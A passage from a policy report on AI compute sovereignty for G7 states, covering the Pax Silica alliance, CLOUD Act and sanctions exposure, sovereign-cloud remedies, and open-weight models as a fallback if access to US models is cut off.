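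Access to chips does not depend on membership either. Singapore was a founding member and signed the San Francisco Declaration. Four days later, the new BIS rule took effect and extended licence requirements for advanced AI chips to Singapore. Canada has never joined, yet Canadian companies can buy the same chips for use at home without a licence. Qatar is a member but obtained its allowance of up to 300,000 chips through a bilateral deal.

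Pax Silica membership may still help a government argue its case for access to chips. In February, the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 proposed a system that would continuously record where its American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. G42 offered it as a model for other Pax Silica countries, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). If such a system worked, it would give Washington better evidence that a partner could keep chips secure than the partner's signature does.

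### The coalition proposed at Evian

The leaders of two American laboratories proposed something closer to a trade, in which allies would accept duties in return for access. At the G7 lunch on 17 June, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI, according to Constantin. Amodei wanted allies to jointly restrict chip sales to China and agree on who could use the strongest models, according to people familiar with the meeting cited in Quartz (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI called for an international testing forum. His colleague Chris Lehane said afterwards that common standards could be "an avenue or pathway" to continued access, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026).

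Under such a bargain, allies would apply agreed safety rules and could expect to keep using the models. However, Lehane did not describe a guarantee, and he expected the United States to lead the process. The executives also have a commercial interest in the idea, because shared rules could protect their foreign sales from orders like the one in June, and limits on chips for China would hold back their rivals. The idea may still be a good one, since allied hospitals and banks also want continuity, but allied governments would need the terms in writing.

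A coalition could also spread its data centres over several countries to use the power and grid capacity each has. This would fit Phillips-Robins and colleagues' proposal that democracies pool their energy and capital. It would work well for running finished models but not for training, so an allied network would probably keep the largest training clusters in the United States and put copies of finished models in Canada, France or Norway. The copies would protect allies against an American power shortage, but an American order could still stop the service unless developers had agreed to leave them running and Washington had accepted this.

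Companies already spread data centres among allies without a coalition. The Spanish company Solaria and an American partner have proposed a data centre of more than 400 megawatts in Brindisi's industrial area, according to Decode39's *Italy signs the Pax Silica declaration*. The defence company Leonardo, Eni and an AI institute in Turin are also bidding together for one of the EU's gigafactories. Because the gigafactories would run largely on American chips, Decode39 sees them as part of the same transatlantic supply chain.

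### Pooling without Washington

Europe already pools computing power through its jointly bought EuroHPC supercomputers. The gigafactories would extend this arrangement to much larger sites, but they also show how hard it is to concentrate shared money in one place.

At the Commission's price of €40,000–50,000 per chip, the EU's €10 billion could buy 200,000 to 250,000 chips for a single site, at least twice as many as Abilene had in December 2025. The EU instead plans to spread the money over up to seven sites, which will please more governments and serve local users well. One large site would be better for training a frontier model, but most of the governments paying for it would not host it.

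Canada has made a series of agreements with European partners. In Munich in February 2026, its AI minister, Evan Solomon, and his German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, signed a declaration of intent and launched a "Sovereign Technology Alliance". They promised to cooperate on secure compute, research and training, and to reduce their dependence on foreign technology. Wildberger said the declaration moved the two countries' earlier digital alliance "from vision to implementation". But the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) gives no budget, site or amount of capacity, and no German company gained a right to Canadian chips.

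The Government of Canada's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026) is looser still, with several points about "exploring" shared interests. A similar *Canada-Finland Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026) followed in April. Canada and the EU also have a Digital Partnership Council, which first met in Montréal in December 2025, and the EU has had digital partnerships with Japan and South Korea since 2022. Regular meetings can help prepare a joint project, but they do not add computing capacity.

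Middle powers could go further and share a large cluster or a model, though this is still a proposal. A model would be easier to share because any number of ministries can run copies of the same open-weight model, whereas members would have to take turns on a cluster's chips. Training a model to the Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10^26 operations would take roughly 67 million H100-hours, or nearly $160 million at the March 2026 contract price. Britain's £500 million Sovereign AI Unit could pay for several such runs.

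That price leaves out staff, data and failed experiments, and the newest frontier models probably need far more computing power. Members would also have to keep paying for new versions. A group that included the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have lithography machines, chip-making materials and fast memory. It would still need chips from Nvidia or another American designer, so American export controls would apply to the hardware.

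### Who pays, who gets served and who is bound

In March, the State Department said it intended to allocate $250 million to a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. If members spent that money on data centres instead, they could buy about 4,900 installed chips, fewer than Isambard-AI has in Bristol. The department also offered up to $50 million for Pax Pass, although the official funding notice showed an estimated total of $0. By mid-November there was no public evidence that the department had paid out either sum, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026).

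Pax Silica's supporters expect most of the money to come from private and state investors, such as Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and Abu Dhabi's Mubadala. These investors could provide far more than the State Department, but they will look for profitable projects, which may not be the ones that allies need most in an emergency. Bean defends Pax Silica but accepts that it has produced few tangible results, and he wants concrete investments by its first anniversary this month. Taxpayers provide a much larger share of the money in Europe's pool, which gives governments a stronger claim to the capacity.

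Money would not settle who gets chips when they run short, as they did in early 2026. The Pax Silica Declaration has no rule for allocating them, and its signatories mainly hope to expand supply, which takes years. The International Energy Agency, set up after the 1973 oil crisis, offers a possible model. Its members must hold oil stocks equal to 90 days of net imports and have agreed to share supplies in an emergency. Members of a compute bloc could similarly reserve some data-centre capacity for one another's hospitals and power grids. EuroHPC JU's access calls give applicants a common procedure, but it was designed for research and innovation, not emergencies.

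The United States has shown little willingness to bind itself. Helberg said in June that the White House "is highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", although it was considering cooperation on threats such as cyberattacks, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, he set out the goal of making American-led systems "the global default" and accused America's opponents of using dependency "as a leash". Macron has the same worry about dependence on American technology. A Carnegie Endowment analysis calls Pax Silica the front end of Washington's effort to promote its own technology.

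The American side can fairly reply that a binding treaty would have taken years to negotiate and the United States might never have joined it, whereas a loose declaration gained 25 signatories in eight months. Bean adds that bilateral agreements let each partner contribute what it does best. Helberg argued that a cautious release of the most advanced models had protected friendly countries from attacks. These points justify a loose forum for minerals, ports and factories, but they give allies no reason to rely on one for access to models. In the European pool, France and Germany have to follow EU law just as smaller members do, but that law does not bind the American government, which controls their chip supply.

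China, the arrangement's main target, objects to it. Its official science newspaper, Science and Technology Daily, called the San Francisco signatories an "exclusive small circle" that politicises and blockades the AI supply chain, in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026). China could respond by restricting minerals or by offering chips and open-weight models to countries outside the group. Bean warns that partners who see no clear benefit may turn to less secure AI. Some members also keep ties to China. Shortly before Italy joined, its participation in an AI conference in Shanghai caused friction with Washington.

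People in member states can object too. Tens of thousands of Filipinos protested in November against a planned Pax Silica hub the size of about 3,000 football fields, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026). A bloc that spreads its sites among allies will need the consent of people who live near those sites, including in G7 countries.

Canada has lost little so far by not signing, but it would lose much more if Washington began to reserve scarce chips, or early access to models, for signatories.

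## Does a data centre on home soil give the state control?

A data centre near Paris is always under French law, but it may be under American law too. The US government can give orders to an American company that runs the servers, and to the developer of an American model that runs on them. The French government has final authority over the site and can close it or send in the police, but it cannot make a foreign company keep supplying chips, software or models.

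### Six layers of control

States base their claims over data centres mainly on two principles of international law, as Richardson, Yi and colleagues explain in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025). The territorial principle lets a state regulate what happens on its soil, and the nationality principle lets it regulate its own companies wherever they work. The host state and the operator's home state can therefore both claim authority over the same servers, and so can the country whose residents' data is on them. A government also needs a way to enforce its claim, such as fines on a company with staff and assets in its territory.

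Cruzes separates legal sovereignty, which concerns whose law applies, from operational sovereignty, the ability to see what a system is doing and change it. A ministry may have legal sovereignty over machines it cannot run without outside help.

| Layer, and the government with a hold on it | What it can compel | What it can block | What it can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory: the host state | Handover of equipment and, under some emergency laws, use of the capacity | Permits, grid power, or the whole site | The building, the machines and local records |
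| Owner: the owner's home state | Sale of the investment | New money | The owner's accounts, but not normally customers' data |
| Operator: the operator's home state | Handover of data that the operator can reach | Service to a particular customer | Logs and customer records |
| Chips: the United States, through its foreign direct product rule | Customer checks and security measures, as conditions of sale | New chips, and resale of old ones | Delivery records, and the site if the buyer has agreed to visits |
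| Cloud software: the vendor's home state | Handover of data that the software sends to the vendor | Updates, support and new licences | The vendor's records |
| Model: the developer's home state | Changes to a model on the developer's servers | New versions, and all use of a model on those servers | Requests that pass through those servers |

The host state has the broadest powers, but only within its borders. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker with its head office in Nijmegen. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packaged most of the company's chips and which the Dutch could not control. European carmakers ran short of chips, and the Dutch suspended their order in November.

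### Who runs the data centres

Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how often a foreign company is the operator. In mid-2024 they used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to look for "sovereign compute projects" in each of 193 countries. They checked the results by hand, and searched Google and industry databases where Perplexity found nothing clear. They found 775 existing and planned projects, worth $360 billion, in 123 countries outside the United States. Where they could, they recorded who ran each site or sold cloud services from it.

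American companies operated 18 percent of the projects but 48 percent by investment value. Among projects described as for AI, their share by value was 56 percent. Domestic operators outside China accounted for 11 percent of the total value, and Chinese companies for 5 percent, mostly at home. The remaining 36 percent was in projects with no known operator. Without those projects, the American share is about three-quarters.

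Richardson and colleagues then estimated how much of the world's compute the US government could claim authority over, through either territory or nationality. They took an estimate that 54 percent of capacity is in the United States and added the American-run share of the rest:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76, or 76 percent.

The 54 percent figure covers large data centres run by cloud and internet companies for any purpose, not AI chips specifically. Replacing it with Epoch AI's figure of 72 percent for AI compute gives a result of 85 percent, or 81 percent if American companies run nothing in China. Washington has a legal argument for authority over these shares, but it would still have to overcome objections from the host countries.

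The sample's search terms favoured projects that somebody had called sovereign, and many of the projects lacked investment figures. The list of operators also mixes Amazon, which runs its customers' computing, with Equinix, which mostly rents space and power to customers who bring their own machines. An American court could order either company to hand over data, but Equinix would usually have no customer files to provide. The data also predate the SoftBank and gigafactory plans. About a quarter of the French projects in the sample had reported delays, cancellations or trouble finding customers, against 12 percent overall, so those planned sites may not all open.

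*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) divides the question into three: where the AI data centres are, which country's companies own them, and which country's companies supply the chips. It examines nine cloud providers, three each from the United States, China and Europe, which together hold about 70 percent of the world market. The providers' customer websites show which "regions", or groups of linked data centres, offer AI chips for hire.

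At the end of 2024, 132 of the 225 cloud regions had AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. They were in 33 countries, nine of which had only chips suited to running finished models. American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to a New York Times report in the NZ Herald. Since 27 of the 132 were in the EU, companies from outside Europe must have run at least 21 of those.

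Thirty-three countries have AI regions on their soil, but only the United States, China and a handful of European states have any run by a domestic company. Only the United States and China host chips from their own suppliers, as Keegan (2025) reports in *Just 32 countries have an AI data center*. Keegan also puts American companies' share of the world's AI chips at 95.5 percent, but this is almost certainly the share of AI regions with American chips, because it matches 126 out of 132 regions.

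The census shows what customers can rent and from whom. It leaves out government supercomputers and smaller local clouds, so JUPITER in Germany and Mistral's campus near Paris do not appear. It also does not measure size, so a region with a few hundred chips counts as much as one with 100,000. The OECD, which uses a similar method, warns that providers do not disclose how many chips they have in each place. The two studies have different limitations but similar findings. Outside the United States, American companies ran 59 percent of the regions in the census and accounted for about half of the investment in the larger sample.

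Host governments have some control before a data centre is built, because they can choose which foreign companies to let in. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2025), in *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world*, compared the locations of American and Chinese clouds in October 2023 with trade and conflict records. Countries hosted more of either power's cloud if they imported more from that power, and much less if they had a history of conflict with it. The pattern suggests that governments do make this choice. It also means that American clouds are common in the G7 partly because governments trusted Washington when the companies built them.

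### What the CLOUD Act allows

In 2013 American investigators served Microsoft with a warrant for emails on a server in Dublin. Microsoft refused, and an appeals court agreed in 2016 that the warrant did not reach abroad. In March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which extended such warrants to data that American providers store abroad.

1. **An investigator obtains an order under ordinary American criminal law.** For the contents of emails or files, this normally means a warrant, and a judge must find probable cause to believe that the data is evidence of a crime. A subpoena is enough for basic details such as a subscriber's name.
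2. **The provider receives the order.** It must produce the data if it has "possession, custody, or control" of it, wherever the server is. Any communications or cloud provider within American jurisdiction has this duty, including some foreign companies that do business in the United States.
3. **The provider decides whether to object.** It can argue that the order is defective or too broad, ask the investigator to go to the customer instead, or point out that compliance would break foreign law. A court may forbid it to tell the customer.
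4. **A judge rules on any objection.** If foreign law forbids the disclosure, the judge weighs the American interest in the data against the other country's interest in protecting it, and may still order the company to comply.

The Act also gave providers a new ground for objecting, which they must raise within 14 days. It applies if the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States, and disclosure would risk breaking the law of a country that has a CLOUD Act agreement with Washington. A provider with French data cannot use this ground by citing French law unless such an agreement exists. The EU began negotiating one in 2019 and still had none by 2025. EU data protection law does not recognise a foreign court order as a sufficient reason to hand over personal data without an international agreement, so the provider may have to break either US or EU law.

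An agreement between the United Kingdom and the United States, in force since October 2022, lets British police send an order straight to an American provider in a serious criminal case, without waiting months for the US government to process a request. American investigators can do the same with British providers, but their orders under the agreement may not target people in the United Kingdom. American prosecutors can still use their ordinary powers outside the agreement to seek a British hospital's data from its American provider. The agreement may allow that provider to raise the special objection, if a court accepts that British law gives providers similar rights.

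The CLOUD Act gives access only to evidence in criminal cases and does not let anyone switch off a service. Lehdonvirta and colleagues name a second route to data, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, under which American agencies have collected foreigners' communications from American providers without a separate warrant for each person. Section 702 is probably the greater risk to a European ministry, which is more likely to be targeted by spies than by prosecutors.

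*Sovereign Compute*, from the newsletter ciphertalk, reports that Microsoft's French subsidiary told a Senate hearing under oath in June 2025 that it could not guarantee that data in France was safe from American authorities. Its representative added that such data had never been handed over to them. A buyer has to decide how much weight to give a power that nobody has yet used against a similar customer.

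Other countries make such demands too. In 2024 a Canadian court ordered the French company OVHcloud to hand data on servers in France, Britain and Australia to the police. A judge upheld the order in September 2025, although French law restricts giving information to foreign authorities outside official channels. OVHcloud has a Canadian subsidiary, and its European ownership did not put the data beyond the reach of another G7 state.

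### When sanctions interrupted a service

US sanctions can cut off a service, which the CLOUD Act cannot do, because they forbid American companies to deal with a person or organisation. In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. According to JusticeInfo, which cites an Associated Press report from May 2025, Khan lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

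Microsoft disputes part of this story. Its president, Brad Smith, said in June that the company had not ended or suspended its services to the court, according to Heise's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Microsoft says the court itself moved Khan to Proton, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft allegedly blocked the email of the Chief Prosecutor*. Microsoft later apologised to a British parliamentary committee for an inaccuracy in its evidence about its dealings with the court. Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that the company maintained that the ICC had decided who could use the accounts.

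These versions disagree about who disconnected the account but agree that the sanctions were the reason. If a supplier may not lawfully serve one of a customer's officials, the customer has little choice about that official's account. Moving the servers to another country would have made no difference, because the sanctions bound Microsoft itself. The rest of the court kept its email, so the case is better evidence of American power over individual users than over whole institutions.

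On 18 August 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned the International Criminal Court's president, Tomoko Akane, a Japanese citizen, according to OFAC's *International Criminal Court-related Designations* (2026). To prepare for further sanctions, the court had stopped using Microsoft's software by late September, Nieuws.nl reported in *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026). On 9 October the Treasury sanctioned the entire court.

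Reports conflict on how the sanctions affected the International Criminal Court's computers. Quell (2026), in *‘Piece by piece’*, wrote that they cut the court off from American technology companies and gave businesses six months to end their ties. But the Treasury issued four licences with the sanctions, and one exempts information technology services, according to Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026). The Russian state agency Sputnik, citing a Dutch newspaper, adds in *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026) that this licence covers business software and has no end date. The exemption is probably real, because Xinhua and Sputnik both describe the licence itself, and the six months in Quell's account match a separate 180-day licence for the court's general operations.

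The court's suppliers may therefore continue to serve it, but only with American permission. The State Department said the 180 days were meant to give the court's member countries, which include the other six G7 states, time to meet American concerns. *US hits International Criminal Court with sweeping sanctions* (Lee, 2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio also expected allies to join the action against the court. In an interview, Anderson's *US sanctions* (2026), the scholar Benjamin Thorne suggested that Washington may regard the ICC as an "institutional pilot". A German or Japanese ministry is a much less likely target because its government, unlike the court, could retaliate.

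Sanctions imposed by governments other than the US can also disrupt services. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU sanctioned Nayara. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within days. Home territory helped somewhat in this case, because an Indian court could put pressure on Microsoft's Indian business.

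The company operating a data centre can also withdraw services without any government's involvement. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after reviewing press allegations about surveillance. Some of the storage was in the Netherlands, but neither the Dutch nor the American government had ordered the step. "We decide what products and services to offer to our customers," Smith (2025) wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*.

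### Remedies

A foreign government might read a customer's data or stop its service, and most remedies are much better against the first than the second.

Encryption is the cheapest safeguard. If a French hospital keeps the keys on its own equipment, an American cloud company ordered to hand over the hospital's data can provide only scrambled files. This works well for archives and backups, but less well for AI, which normally has to decrypt data to process it.

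"Confidential computing" narrows that gap by processing data in a protected area that the cloud operator cannot look into, a feature of recent Nvidia chips. The customer's system releases the decryption key only after checking a digital certificate that the chip and its software are genuine. Because the certificate depends on the manufacturer's keys, the customer must still trust American chipmakers, though no longer the American cloud company. Encryption also would not keep a service running after an order to stop it.

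Having a local company run the software under licence addresses a different weakness, the foreign vendor's access to customer data. In France, Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which runs Microsoft's cloud software, and Thales controls S3NS, which runs Google's. The American vendor supplies the software but should hold no customer data, so an order to hand data over would yield little. The vendor could still stop sending updates, and a cloud that handles sensitive data cannot go long without security fixes.

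France tests such arrangements through SecNumCloud, a certificate from its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI. A certified provider must have its head office in the EU and keep customers' data there. A single non-EU shareholder may hold at most 24 percent of the company, and all non-EU shareholders together at most 39 percent. S3NS obtained the certificate in December 2025, which shows that a service can pass France's strictest public test for cloud providers while running on Google's software. Allowing this is reasonable if the aim is to keep foreign courts away from the data, but certification does not prove that the service could survive a break with Google. The EU's proposed sovereignty levels would set stricter requirements for software, but only at the top of the scale.

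The hyperscalers prefer to keep ownership and change how they operate. Amazon opened a "European Sovereign Cloud" in Brandenburg in January 2026, with separate German companies and staff in the EU. Amazon still owns those companies, so an American judge could find that Amazon controls their data. The local managers might cite European law and refuse to comply with an order to hand it over, but no court has yet tested this.

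Stanford HAI reviewed the sovereignty offers of Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI and found that they increase domestic control over infrastructure, data and the local use of models, but often shift a country's dependence rather than remove it. OpenAI's offer may give a country better access to frontier models without more control over the underlying systems, according to CIO Dive's summary.

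CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum* criticises governments for now demanding full operational control, and sometimes majority local ownership, on top of strong security and local data centres. It also points out that a country can have sovereign AI without a sovereign cloud. That is true when a ministry runs an open-weight model on its own servers, but one that rents servers still has to consider which courts its operator must obey.

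### One site in France

Suppose a Gulf state's investment fund owns 40 percent of a data centre near Lille. A French company leases the building and runs the servers, which have Nvidia chips. A French ministry uses an American model hosted there.

| Party | What it could stop | What it could not stop |
|---|---|---|
| French government | The whole site, or a sale of it to another foreign buyer | An American decision to withhold chips, updates or the model |
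| Gulf fund, or its government | Its share of the money for expansion, and any decision on which it has a veto | Servers already running, while the operator's lease lasts |
| French operator | Service to any customer, within its contracts and French law | A supplier's withdrawal |
| Nvidia | Updates, repairs and licensed software | Ordinary use of the chips, which Nvidia says have no remote off switch |
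| American developer | A model on its own servers, at once; new versions of a model that it has copied to the site | A copy that runs without contacting the developer, although the licence may forbid further use |
| US government | New chips, resale of old ones, and the services of Nvidia and the developer | The operator's other work, unless the operator depends on American business or banks |

The Gulf fund has the least power over daily operations, even though it looks like the most foreign element. Its stake would matter more if it were in the operator, because at 40 percent it would break both SecNumCloud limits and the ministry might have to take its sensitive work elsewhere. France could also have examined the purchase in advance, since it screens non-EU investors seeking more than a quarter of the votes in a company in a sensitive field.

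American investigators with a warrant would have to go to whichever company holds the data. If the ministry's questions go to the developer's servers, the developer may have to hand over whatever it keeps. If the model runs near Lille and sends no data back to the developer, the developer has nothing to hand over, and investigators would have to approach the French operator. They could do so directly if the operator had a large enough business in the United States. Otherwise, they would need help from the French authorities.

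The cheapest way for the ministry to improve its position would be to change the model. Switching to an open-weight model, or to a Mistral model with a copy kept on site, would remove the only American supplier that could end the service within minutes. Buying out the Gulf fund would cost far more and leave that supplier in place.

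## How much does domestic compute protect against a cut-off?

An American order could stop a French ministry's AI model within minutes. The US government may never give such an order, but if it did, the ministry's own data centre might not help. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain where this power comes from. Global networks for money and information tend to form around a few hubs, because newcomers join the hub that most others already use. Companies build the hubs for profit, but a state with legal authority over one can use it to watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or to shut others out (the "chokepoint effect").

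The state also needs laws and agencies that let it give the order. In 2019 the United States and its allies could, if they agreed with one another, both monitor SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments, and cut countries off from it. On the internet, the United States could watch traffic but lacked the institutions to cut other countries off. Access to AI models looked similar until June 2026, when the Commerce Department cut it off with an export licence requirement. According to a Longreads summary of their later Wired article, Farrell and Newman warned allies that they were exposed in the same way in F-35 fighter maintenance, dollar payments and Starlink internet.

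### When Washington might cut off an ally

A cut-off is most likely when officials fear an urgent danger, one department can act alone, and Americans barely notice the effects. The June order met the first two conditions. But Anthropic could not check nationality, so its American customers lost the models too, which gave Washington a reason to settle quickly. A trusted-partner scheme would need identity checks to work, but those checks would also make it easier to exclude allies. Once developers can verify nationality, a similar order could spare American customers and last much longer.

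A political quarrel could also lead to a cut-off. In March 2025, during a dispute over peace talks, the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week and suspended Ukraine's access to some commercial satellite images. But Ukraine is not a treaty ally, and it had far less to retaliate with than Germany or Japan.

The main restraint on an American cut-off is commercial. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, although the June order overrode that commercial interest. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that European and Asian customers are already looking for less erratic suppliers. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that fear of another ban may push countries towards Chinese AI. If so, each cut-off makes the next one more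 damaging to the United States, but a government that expects an imminent attack may accept the damage.

Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that the June interruption was an aberration, because governments tend to reuse a tool once it has worked. The White House's request in September to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute supports their argument. Both interruptions ended within three weeks. Throughout 2025 and 2026, by contrast, G7 companies could buy AI chips for use in their own countries without a licence. Two interruptions are too few to calculate a probability, but they justify planning to lose a model for several weeks. A refusal to supply chips that lasts for years looks much less likely but would do far more damage.

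### Six kinds of disruption

The table compares a state that has its own data centres with one that rents all its compute abroad. The durations are rough estimates, based on the assumption that both states already have copies of their data, stored open-weight models and trained staff.

| What happens | State with domestic compute | State that rents abroad |
|---|---|---|
| A developer withdraws its model | Switches to an open-weight model within days and loses some quality | Does the same on a rented cloud, if it finds capacity |
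| A provider suspends a cloud account | Restarts critical services at home within days; moving the rest takes months | Needs another provider, which may face the same order |
| Washington refuses new chips | Carries on for several years with a shrinking share of world compute | Notices little, as long as it can still rent chips elsewhere |
| Updates and repairs stop | Carries on for months if the machines are online, perhaps years if they are isolated | Notices little unless its provider loses support too |
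| Electricity fails at home | Has hours or days of backup power | Keeps its servers, but local users may be offline |
| Chip fabrication in Asia stops | Carries on for several years with the chips it has | Faces higher prices at once and competes for scarce capacity |

Domestic compute gives the least protection when a developer withdraws a single model. Anthropic's older models kept working in June, and any cloud with spare chips could have run an open-weight model. A ministry would have needed a replacement that its staff had already tested, and a domestic data centre would not have helped without one.

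Owning machines helps most when a provider suspends a cloud account, as long as the customer has already copied its data. The International Criminal Court had months of warning and stopped using Microsoft's software before Washington sanctioned the whole institution, but a hospital might have no warning. The EU's proposed cloud law would allow public bodies up to 12 months to change provider, which gives some idea of how long an orderly move takes. A domestic reserve would have to run the most urgent services until the move was complete.

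If the United States cut off new chips, a country's existing chips would fail slowly. Meta reported roughly 200 interruptions from faulty GPUs and their memory during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s in 2024. Even if every fault had destroyed a chip, a cluster failing at that rate would still have about three-quarters of its chips after three years. The country's share of world computing capacity would shrink much faster. If world capacity kept doubling every nine months, a fixed stock of chips would fall to a sixteenth of its original share in the same period.

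The same chips would also become more useful over time. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that every eight months, better methods halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality. At that rate, after three years a blockaded country could train today's models with about a twentieth of the computing power they need now. Its hospitals would probably have better AI than they do today, even though its developers could not compete at the frontier.

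Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that chips are a permanent chokepoint, partly because of a fast-growing grey market. But that market would be little help to a German ministry, which cannot buy smuggled GPUs. If Washington blocked chip exports, countries that build their own data centres would be hurt more than those that rent computing capacity, at least until Washington restricted renting as well.

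Without updates, the machines would keep running but become easier to attack. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost about $1,000, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Attackers could likewise study published fixes to find weaknesses in a data centre that never received them. Disconnecting the data centre from the internet would reduce the risk but also cut off many of its users. Local technicians could replace fans and power supplies and take parts from broken servers, but they could not make new GPUs.

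Relying only on domestic compute can leave a service vulnerable to a power failure. Most of Spain and Portugal lost electricity for hours on 28 April 2025, and a service that ran only on Iberian servers would have depended on diesel generators. The usual protection is a second site in another country, so a government that keeps all its compute at home gives up some reliability.

A halt to fabrication in Asia, for example after an earthquake or a blockade of Taiwan, would stop computing capacity from growing everywhere, including in the United States. A country with its own chips would roughly keep its share of global capacity, whereas a country that rents would have to bid against American companies for capacity that nobody could expand. Buying from both Nvidia and AMD would not help much. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026)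 explains that a second chip designer adds little security if both rely on the same factory.

### Open-weight models as the fallback

How much a country loses by switching to an open-weight model depends on how far such models trail the leading closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows every day until a better open model appears, so a country has a worse fallback if it loses access just before a release than just after.

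Most other estimates of the gap are longer. A Hugging Face report puts it at two to five months, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). Epoch AI calculated an average of four months for January to May 2026, which it compared to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests may be the better guide, because developers cannot tune a model to questions they have never seen.

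The lag also depends on the task. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the British government's institute put the lag in cyber capabilities at four to seven months in August. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American test of an earlier model, Kimi K3, on a simulated company network that took 32 steps to break into. Kimi reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the best closed models, tested with their safeguards off, succeeded six or seven times. Such a lag would hardly matter to a doctor who uses AI to write up notes, but it could matter a great deal to a security team that has to find a flaw before an attacker does.

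Running such a model takes fewer chips than the size of national programmes might suggest. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked chips to run it. At $51,000 per installed chip, 64 chips would cost about $3.3 million. In principle, Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips could hold 85 copies. Each copy can serve only a limited number of people at once, so a national service would need many copies. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a domestic service for government and critical infrastructure would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars, which is a small fraction of the price of a gigafactory.

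The best open-weight models are Chinese, which is a more awkward problem. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The controls would cover models that companies deploy on servers abroad, but not access over the internet to models in China, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A G7 government needs nearly the opposite, because Beijing can cut off online access to models in China but cannot switch off copies running abroad.

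China has not stopped its companies from releasing models openly, though. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a state-affiliated account announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* argues that Beijing supports open models partly as a hedge against American chip controls. That gives Beijing a reason to keep allowing releases, but perhaps not of its best models.

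The United States could also restrict the fallback. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports from July that Washington was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. But the framework it finished in August explicitly does not restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the weights themselves, keep enough chips to run them and regularly practise switching to them. A government that distrusts Chinese models could store Ergo instead and accept roughly three more months of lag. Britain may soon have another option, because a consortium is training an open-weight model on Isambard-AI and plans to release it by the end of 2026.

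### What allies could withhold in return

A country might also deter a cut-off by threatening to withhold something the United States needs.

| State | What it could withhold | How fast it would hurt | Cost to the state itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's lithography machines, spare parts and servicing | Months for servicing, a year or more for new machines | Lost sales, and possibly the loss of light sources that ASML makes in San Diego |
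| Germany | Zeiss's mirrors and Trumpf's lasers for ASML | Many months, as ASML's output falls | Damage to a Dutch company and to European chip plans |
| Japan | Photoresists, silicon wafers and coating machines | Weeks to months for photoresists, which do not keep long | Customers who switch suppliers permanently, and tension with its main military ally |
| United Kingdom | New processor designs from Arm | Years, because customers keep the designs they have | Lost licence income, and customers who move to rival designs |
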